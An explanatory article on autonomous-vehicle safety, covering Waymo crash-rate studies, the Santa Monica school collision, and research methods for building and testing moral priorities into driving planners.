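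Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

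Waymo published that study itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, released one in July 2026, the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It had to deal with a large difference in reporting. Until 2025, US rules required AV companies to report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes, and a third of those that cause injury, unreported to the police.

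The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of an AV's expensive sensors, which a light bump can break. They began with 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and excluded those that weren't real crashes or that happened off public roads or under manual control. Of the remaining 736, they judged that a person would have reported 80 and might have reported another 79.

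Sixty-four of those 159 crashes involved Waymo cars with no human driver. These cars drove about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was no lower in Austin, though Waymo had only two crashes there.

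Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers seem to have erred against Waymo. They counted all the doubtful cases. They found signs of police involvement in the reports for only 68% of the crashes they had confidently classed as reportable.

The total is much more informative than the figures for individual crash types. The table applies the human rates from the study to Waymo's 50 million miles.

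| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's actual number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 203 | 64 |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 22 | 2 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 4.2 | 1 |
| Involving a cyclist | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fatal | 1.1 | 0 |

The difference between 203 and 64 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The absence of fatal crashes could easily be, since a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one. The result for cyclists is also uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many.

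That is compatible with the significant reduction Kusano and colleagues found for cyclists, because they counted only injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues note that AV companies' reports are more likely than police records to include extremely minor contact with cyclists and pedestrians.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be with separate data, because both use the same federal crash reports and mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. An error in the mileage would affect both, although Waymo would have to have overstated it about threefold to cancel the 68% difference. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

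### What the crash rates leave out

Both studies compare Waymo with human drivers in general, including those who are drunk or texting. Streetsblog argues in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* that this standard is far too low, and Britain's Department for Transport rejected the average driver as a benchmark for the same reason. With 68% fewer crashes than average, Waymo's cars would also crash less than careful drivers unless the average driver crashed more than about three times as often as a careful one. Teoh and colleagues did not estimate that ratio.

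Some of the reduction in injuries also comes from cars being empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show better driving. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Those extra miles add traffic, which a rate per mile doesn't measure.

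Waymo's cars may also have driven on different roads from the human drivers. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, Teoh and colleagues could not tell whether Waymo's cars were using easier streets. They excluded freeways because Waymo did not drive on them without a human during the study. Waymo later did so, until California barred its cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Sinkewicz reports that Waymo issued a recall over closed freeway lanes a few days after the ban. Neither crash study can show how safe the cars were on freeways.

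### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It turned left at a stop sign and drove empty past five cars queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car, hurried between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the Waymo's path.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the car's speed as 17 mph. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The car braked, hit the girl and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

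Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it touched her. Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports that, according to Waymo's computer modelling, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports that Waymo attributed this figure to a peer-reviewed model but did not name it. The description fits NIEON. If the figure is right, the faster reaction mattered a great deal, because a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

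Philip Koopman, an AV safety expert and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that quick reactions are only one way to avoid a crash. He told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and would not have needed an emergency stop. Waymo's comparison can't test this claim because it puts the attentive human in the same situation as the car, presumably at the same 17 mph, and covers only what would have happened next.

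A rough calculation shows how much the earlier speed mattered. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over any given braking distance:

impact speed² = starting speed² − reduction from braking

The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to about 6, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. The simulated human slowed from 17 mph to 14, a reduction of 17² − 14² = 93. The square root of each reduction is the highest starting speed from which the car would have stopped in time, or 15.9 mph with the Waymo's braking and 9.6 mph with the simulated human's.

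| Starting speed | Impact speed with the Waymo's braking | Impact speed with the simulated human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | no contact | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | no contact | 7 mph |
| 9 mph | no contact | no contact |

This assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance ahead of the car, and that the car braked over the same distance and equally hard at every speed. But a slower driver covers less ground before starting to brake, which leaves more room to stop. If the simulated human took one second to react and then slowed by 7 metres per second every second, the highest safe speed would rise from about 10 mph to about 14 mph. If the Waymo braked equally hard, it would have started about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human, and its highest safe speed would stay near 16 mph. A slower car would also have arrived later, when the girl might already have crossed.

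On these figures, the Waymo would have stopped in time at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier. A human with the model's reactions would have needed to go even slower. Koopman's careful driver therefore drives well below the posted limit when children are getting out of cars nearby. Many human drivers don't, and one who passed the queue at 25 mph would have hit the girl at 23 mph or more. Waymo can fairly claim that its car did better than those drivers, but its 14 mph figure is not evidence that 17 mph was a careful speed at that place and time.

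NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January into whether a Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. In its opening document, the agency mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

Neither federal agency appears to have announced a conclusion. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), from 9 November, mentions the investigation but no outcome. The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause, and its account differs slightly from NHTSA's, in which the girl came from behind a double-parked SUV. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video could also help show whether a driver watching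 the queue would have expected a child to step out of it.

### What crashes reveal about priorities

In the Santa Monica emergency, the car had no apparent reason to choose between people. Braking was best for the girl and had little downside for anyone else, so both a selfish planner and an altruistic one would have braked. The difference between 6 mph and 14 mph reflects how quickly a driver can respond, and a car can respond quickly whatever the weights in its cost function.

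The speed beforehand is more revealing. Driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer. The car was empty, so slowing down would have delayed no passenger, though it might have held up drivers behind or the next customer. Waymo's planner may have given those seconds too much weight compared with the danger to a hidden child. It may also have failed to predict that children would get out of cars in a queue, in which case the fault was in its prediction rather than its priorities. Outsiders can't tell which from the crash alone, just as they can't tell whether a human driver was selfish or misjudged a gap.

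A reference driver could help here if the simulation began before the car turned the corner. Waymo says that ReD can represent this kind of anticipation, but its designers would have to set its preferences for speed and safety, in effect deciding how many seconds a careful driver gives up for a child who may not be there. The result would depend on the moral priority they chose, so it couldn't be independent evidence of what that priority should be.

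Crash totals have a similar limitation because they leave out how vehicles behave when they don't crash. One fleet might steer so precisely that it passes cyclists with half a metre to spare and almost never touches them. Another might wait until it can leave a metre and a half. Both could have the same low crash rate, but cyclists would feel very differently about them.

Separate rates for pedestrians, cyclists and occupants would at least show who bears the risk, but measuring them takes a lot of driving. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would have about one reportable crash with a cyclist every 20 million miles. It would have to drive roughly two billion miles before a 20% difference from that rate, in either direction, could be clearly distinguished from chance.

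Incidents in which nobody gets hurt are more common and may provide better evidence. Reuters reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars around school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Crash rates don't include such a violation if the car hits no one, however close it comes to a child. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the problem, but most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened after the company said the fix was in place. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

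## Driving policies built from human values

Crash rates and replays show how well a car protects people, but engineers need another way to choose the weights in its planner. Some researchers write down a moral principle and have the planner calculate with it. Others collect people's choices, then fit a formula to them or train software to predict them.

### Three rules for dividing risk

Written rules usually start from risk, meaning probability times harm. Suppose an empty AV can overtake a cyclist in two ways while a car carrying only its driver approaches. Option A passes closer to the cyclist, and option B passes closer to the oncoming car. The figures are invented, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

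| | Cyclist | Oncoming driver |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.20% × 0.4 = 0.00080 | 0.01% × 0.3 = 0.00003 |
| Option B | 0.06% × 0.4 = 0.00024 | 0.20% × 0.3 = 0.00060 |

The total rule minimises the sum of everyone's risk. The worst-off rule minimises the largest risk any one person bears, and the equality rule minimises the difference between people's risks.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
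|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.00083 | 0.00084 | A |
| Worst-off | 0.00080 | 0.00060 | B |
| Equality | 0.00077 | 0.00036 | B |

The total rule favours A by only 0.00001. If the oncoming driver's true risk in option B were 2% lower than estimated, B would have the lower total, and a planner is unlikely to predict other people's movements that precisely. The other two rules favour B by much wider margins, so moderate errors would not change their results.

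Each rule gives a bad answer in some cases. The total rule would repeatedly put nearly all the risk on cyclists for a tiny reduction in total risk. The equality rule would select a third option that exposed both people to a risk of 0.00100, because their risks would be equal, although both would be in more danger than under A or B. The worst-off rule would expose ten people to a risk of 0.00059 each to spare one person a risk of 0.00060.

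Designers also have to decide whom to compare. If three people in the oncoming car shared the 0.00060 equally, each would bear 0.00020, and the cyclist would become the worst-off person in option B.

A planner can combine the rules by giving the total and the difference each a weight and adding them. It then chooses B unless the total's weight is more than about 41 times the difference's. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner also combines several ethical considerations in its cost function. Suryana and colleagues cite critics who say it is unclear how the designers of such planners chose the principles and resolved conflicts between them. For example, a statement that the car considers both total risk and fairness would not tell a reader that the choice changes at a factor of about 41.

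### Extra weight for some road users

A planner can also count some people's risk more heavily than others'. In the invented case, counting the cyclist's risk 2% more than the driver's is enough for the total rule to select B.

*Socially sensitive autonomous vehicles?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the abstract of a 2025 paper by Meixin Zhu and colleagues that uses such weights. Their scheme assesses the risk connected with each road user separately and weights it by the category of road user, which they call "social concern". It then combines the weighted risks into a single "behavioral belief", which guides the car's decision. They call this last step human-plausible cognitive encoding. That name describes how the scheme combines information, so it isn't evidence that the weights match what people value.

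In tests on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark for planners, the scheme reduced overall risk by 26.3% and risk to vulnerable road users by 22.9%. Vulnerable road users' share of the remaining risk therefore rose slightly. If they had borne 40% of the risk before, they would bear about 42% of what remained. In accidents, protection improved more for vulnerable road users (51.7%) than for all road users (17.6%). Both results are welcome if the goal is to lower total risk, but someone concerned with its distribution might ask why, despite the extra weight given to cyclists and pedestrians, their risk in ordinary driving fell by less than the average.

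### Scoring a path by people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues' method of scoring an overtake for a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist doesn't use risk at all. It asks how well a path satisfies each person's reasons:

path score = balance × (weight × policymaker's score + weight × driver's score + weight × cyclist's score)

Each person's score starts at 1 and decays towards 0 once the car crosses a threshold. A companion paper, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), sets the thresholds using published studies of cyclists and drivers. The driver loses patience after ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. The cyclist minds a car closer than 8 metres, and minds it more after five seconds. The policymaker objects as soon as the car crosses the centre line.

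Because all the scores decay at the same rate, being one metre over the line at any moment lowers the policymaker's score as much as waiting one second beyond the tenth lowers the driver's. With equal weights, a car that would have to wait five seconds too long could drive more than four metres over the line and still get a higher combined score than if it waited. Nobody asked policymakers or drivers whether they would accept this trade-off between law and time.

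The cyclist's formula also helps explain why the closest overtake scored best in the earlier simulation. With a threshold of 8 metres, the cyclist's score is 0.22 when the car is half a metre away and 0.27 when it is a metre and a half away. Most cyclists would notice a far bigger difference between the two. A formula that fell steeply below a metre and a half would probably have favoured a wider pass.

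The "balance" term is supposed to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when all three people have the same weight and 0 when one of them has none. However, it depends only on the weights, so if they are fixed, it multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path the car chooses. Suryana and colleagues report that it roughly halves the scores when the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. A cyclist with a weight of 0.01 therefore gets no protection from the term, though it could help a regulator compare two sets of weights.

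In the companion paper, the car looks for a new path when anyone's score falls below 0.7. In the simulation, a car without this trigger followed the cyclist to the end of the road in 35 seconds, while a car with it overtook the cyclist and finished in 18. A few seconds of impatience lowered the driver's score enough to trigger the search, and the planner could then reduce the penalty for breaking the law by entering the forbidden lane.

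The threshold for each person can't work as a veto here. By the cyclist's formula, a car closer than about 6.2 metres scores below the threshold of 0.7, so no overtake on a road seven metres wide could meet it. Suryana and colleagues say that the alarm only signals a conflict and that choosing between the alternatives needs further work. They also acknowledge that the alarm leaves out much of what drivers consider, such as oncoming traffic and visibility on hills.

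The scoring may be more useful for inspecting cars than for driving them. A regulator could work out which weights would have made a car's chosen path the best one, without seeing the manufacturer's code. This would work even for an end-to-end network with no explicit weights, provided the regulator accepted the formulas for what each person wants.

### Ethical goal functions

Gros and colleagues' earlier surveys asked how relevant each moral attribute was, which gave engineers little guidance on how to weigh one attribute against another. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked people to make these trade-offs. Each participant saw 24 pairs of outcomes and, for each pair, chose one outcome or declined to choose. The outcomes differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility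 for the danger, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the car's action and environmental harm.

The result is an ethical goal function, a formula that ranks a car's options in two stages:

1. If one option leads to no harm or a minor injury and the other to a serious injury or death, choose the less harmful one.
2. If both fall in the same group, add up the weights for all six attributes and choose the option with the higher total. Life-and-death cases have one set of weights and milder cases have another.

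The main experiment didn't test the first stage, though it seems hard to dispute. Gros and colleagues never showed participants a pair that mixed the two groups, because a pilot study with ten people led them to expect that physical harm would decide every such choice. The rule also makes small prediction errors important, because the other five attributes can stop mattering if the car's estimate of an injury changes from "minor" to "serious".

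The second stage can produce startling results. These are some of the weights that Gros and colleagues first estimated for life-and-death cases:

| Feature of the outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severe injury | +0.455 |
| Death | −0.697 |
| Victim fully responsible for the danger | 0 |
| Victim not responsible | −1.90 |
| Severe traffic violation by the car | −1.87 |

Suppose the car can either kill a pedestrian who caused the danger or severely injure one who didn't, with everything else equal. The first option scores −0.697 and the second scores 0.455 − 1.90 = −1.445, so the function ranks killing the first pedestrian above injuring the second. It would also rank a lawful manoeuvre that killed someone above a severe traffic violation that badly injured the same person.

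Participants might not endorse either result. When Gros and colleagues asked participants which attributes a car should always consider, all named physical harm, but only 15% named responsibility and 13% named legality. Many doubted whether people who are more to blame should suffer worse injuries.

The weights are also uncertain. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, so it is hard to separate the effects of different attributes. Gros and colleagues then removed several of them and tested a simpler version on answers that had not been used to fit it. It correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two options, compared with 50% for guessing. The attributes therefore influenced people's choices, but the formula is a poor substitute for asking people because it gets more than a third of their choices wrong.

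Gros and colleagues present the function as a starting point. They plan to show people simulated decisions with the reasons for them, and to revise the weights when people object. The death of the responsible pedestrian would be a good case to show first.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Instead of naming attributes, researchers can show people two drives, ask which is better and train software to assign a reward that fits the answers. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

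chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If two drives have equal rewards, the chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A difference of 1 gives the drive with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training estimates the rewards from people's answers. If people prefer waiting behind a cyclist to a one-metre pass in 80 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is about 1.39. If they prefer the one-metre pass to a half-metre pass equally often, the difference between waiting and the half-metre pass is about 2.77, and the model predicts that 94% of answers will favour waiting. It can therefore rank drives that nobody has compared directly. The car then trains on this reward in simulation.

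This model measures how consistently people choose rather than how much they care, as does the formula that Sütfeld and colleagues fitted to choices in virtual reality. If everyone slightly preferred a gap of 1.1 metres to one of 1 metre, the model would treat the difference as enormous.

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this method to crash dilemmas. Their software takes over from another driving model when braking can't prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. They wrote 200 scenarios and a codebook that gives the "utilitarian" action for each one, which is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. Two people then compared drives and said which was more ethical. The learned reward made up 70% of the training signal, and a hand-written safety reward made up 30%.

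After two million training steps, the software gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues trained it without human feedback, using only the hand-written reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that people reward self-sacrifice and dislike actively redirecting harm, and that the software learned ethics as people practise it.

A technical failure seems at least as likely. The software trained on human feedback swerved right but never left, although swerving left was the utilitarian answer in half of the scenarios. A dislike of redirecting harm should discourage swerving in either direction, and self-sacrifice does not explain a preference for one side. According to one of the paper's captions, the result was poor because the reward model had fitted noise in the preferences. This explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that the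 software faithfully learned human ethics.

The paper also tested a "Kantian" version, in which the correct action was always to stay on course. A car could pass this test without responding to its surroundings, so Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat it as a check that the training ran properly.

### Separating what a value means from how much it counts

Two people who disagree about whether to overtake may differ on how safe it is or on how much weight to give safety. The experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed gave safety as a reason both to wait and to pass. A single learned reward mixes the two kinds of disagreement.

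Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate them. In their example, a traveller chooses between two routes:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The first two columns show what the values mean for each route, based on travel time and fuel. The weights describe the traveller, who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. She still takes the slower highway because it saves so much fuel. She would go through the city only if she weighted efficiency more than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability. Knowing which value matters most to someone therefore isn't enough to predict their choice.

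The method first trains a neural network for each value on comparisons of how much better one route is than another by that value alone. These comparisons use the Bradley–Terry formula to measure the size of the difference, which ordinary choices don't reveal. The method then uses the routes a particular traveller takes to search for the weights that would explain them.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated firefighters and on simulated travellers in part of Shanghai's road network. The software reproduced the travellers' routes almost perfectly, but it didn't always recover the weights they gave each value. One traveller gave sustainability no weight, comfort 33% and efficiency 67%. The software estimated 15%, 41% and 45%. Driving on fast roads in the simulation also tended to use less fuel, so different weights on efficiency and sustainability could explain the same routes.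 As a result, part of this traveller's concern for time looked like concern for the environment.

The same confusion could arise on real roads. A driver who slows near a school may be protecting children or avoiding a bumpy ride over the speed humps, and software trained on her driving couldn't distinguish between the two motives.

The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means. Cyclists and drivers may disagree about what counts as a safe gap. If the software learned one shared meaning of safety from drivers, it would infer from a cyclist's objection to a close pass that the cyclist gives safety unusual weight, when the cyclist may just know more about what the pass is like.

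### Testing a car's moral behaviour

A car's driving policy has to be checked, which is difficult when people disagree about what the car should do. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering. The tester changes one feature of a scenario and checks whether the car's behaviour changes as it should, without having to specify the right behaviour in either version.

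Tang and colleagues propose four tests for unavoidable collisions:

- Changing a pedestrian's age, gender, height or skin tone should not change the car's path.
- The car should be less likely to hit a person than an animal.
- If one lane contains fewer people than the other, the car should hit no more than that smaller number.
- The car should be more likely to hit people who are breaking traffic rules than people who are obeying them.

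Researchers tried the approach on the driving system built into VTD, a commercial simulator. They started the car at a high enough speed, such as 100 km/h, that it could not avoid a collision. When a woman was ahead of the car and a girl was in the left lane, the car tended to hit the girl. In another scenario, it hit a pedestrian and spared a boar.

These results don't show that the system valued women above girls or boars above people. The woman was directly ahead, so a car that swerves left around any obstacle would also have hit the girl. Swapping the two pedestrians would show which explanation is right, but Tang and colleagues don't report doing this or say how many runs they did. The system may also have failed to recognise the girl. Tang and colleagues cite research in which detection software missed children 20% more often than adults. Fixing that problem would require changing the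 perception software, because changing the planner's weights would have no effect on it.

The fourth test rests on weaker evidence than the others. Tang and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of people would hit a girl crossing on red rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. But the girl was straight ahead and the car had to swerve to hit the woman, so some respondents may have preferred not to swerve. Bigman and Gray found only a bare majority in favour of sparing people who obey the law.

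The tests also leave out cases where the principles conflict, so passing all four would not show how a car handles them. If two people are crossing illegally in one lane and one person is crossing legally in the other, the third principle favours hitting the one person and the fourth favours hitting the two.

The first test would need changing before anyone used it for ordinary driving. A car would currently fail it for slowing down more for a child than for an adult, which the British draft principles seem to call for. A better version would allow extra care for vulnerable people but forbid the car from shifting danger onto somebody because of their age.

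Everyday versions of these tests would be easy to write. For example, the car shouldn't pass closer to a cyclist when the cyclist starts to wobble or when the passenger is late. A tester could run both tests on an end-to-end network without knowing its weights.

### Whose values the systems contain

None of these projects reports a test in a real car, and drivers supplied few of the values.

| Project | Who supplied the values | Whether they were drivers | What the researchers tested it on |
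|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The researchers, drawing on AV ethics and neuroscience | No group of drivers named | 2,000 benchmark scenarios |
| Reasons-based scoring (Suryana and colleagues) | The researchers, with thresholds from published studies | The studies covered drivers and cyclists | A simulated overtake |
| Ethical goal function (Gros and colleagues) | 87 people from a Dutch campus, mostly students | About 8% travelled mainly by car | Other answers to the same survey |
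| Ethical Decision Head (Mbrice and colleagues) | Two college raters, plus the researchers' codebook | Not reported | Numerical descriptions of crashes |
| Value-system learning (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues) | Simulated agents | No | Simulated fires and routes |
| Moral testing (Tang and colleagues) | Public surveys, the German ethics code and theories of values | Not selected as drivers | A driving simulator |

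More than half of Gros and colleagues' participants mainly cycled or walked. Some of them probably also drive, but their answers are closer to a cyclist's or pedestrian's priorities than to a driver's. That may be an advantage, since people outside the car bear much of the risk. But a manufacturer couldn't describe the resulting function as copying trustworthy drivers, because nobody selected the participants for how they drive.

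Mbrice and colleagues required that their two raters had never studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics, because they wanted untrained intuitions. They acknowledge that two people are too few to distinguish a common intuition from a personal quirk.

### Averaging, voting and who loses

Even people in a small, similar group disagree. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement among their participants was 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues argue that this reflects real moral differences, since participants passed attention checks. The researchers still fitted one set of weights to everybody, which produces something close to an average.

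The choice between averaging and voting can determine what the car does. Suppose 60 of 100 people care only about total risk, and the other 40 care only about the difference between people's risks. In the case of the cyclist and the oncoming car, the 60 prefer option A and the 40 prefer option B. A vote picks A. If the planner instead averages their weights, it gives 0.6 to the total and 0.4 to the difference:

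- Option A: 0.6 × 0.00083 + 0.4 × 0.00077 = 0.00081
- Option B: 0.6 × 0.00084 + 0.4 × 0.00036 = 0.00065

The average picks B because the 60 see little difference between the options, while the 40 see a large one. Under a vote, the 40 lose every time this situation arises, because the same majority always wins, and the cyclist bears a risk of 0.00080. Averaging moves most of the danger to the oncoming driver, and the 60 lose by only 0.00001 in total risk.

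Averaging seems fairer in this case, but it can give a few people great influence. Only three of the 100 would have to care about the difference for the planner to choose B. The result also depends on the units, and the planner would choose A again if the difference were measured on a scale that made it a hundred times smaller. People who knew how the average worked could exaggerate their concerns to change the result, whereas a vote between two options gives them no reason to exaggerate.

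Averaging people's preferred manoeuvres would be worse than averaging their weights. If half the public wanted the car to stay behind the cyclist and half wanted it to move fully into the other lane, the average would put the car halfway into the other lane, with little room on either side.

Bradley–Terry training hides disagreement in another way. If one rater always prefers swerving and another always prefers staying on course, the two options end up with equal rewards, just as they would if neither rater had a preference. The car then treats a choice that divides people as one that doesn't matter, and either chance or the hand-written part of the reward decides it.

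When most raters share a preference, the model learns that preference but not how strongly the minority objects. If 70 drivers mildly prefer a close pass and 30 cyclists are terrified of it, the reward favours the close pass. Recruiting more cyclists would change the outcome, so the choice of raters influences the result as much as the choice of formula.

Gros and colleagues suggest looking for subgroups whose members agree more closely and building a goal function for each. This would at least show who disagrees with whom. But a fleet owner would still have to pick one function for a given road, and a cyclist can't choose which one the approaching car uses. They also suggest separate functions for different countries. This would respect national differences but wouldn't help minorities within a country.

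A limit on individual risk more directly protects those who would lose out, because no vote or average can override it. If nobody may bear a risk above 0.00050, the risk to the cyclist rules out option A, and the risk to the oncoming driver rules out option B. The AV would have to wait until the oncoming car had passed, so the drivers queuing behind it would lose out instead.
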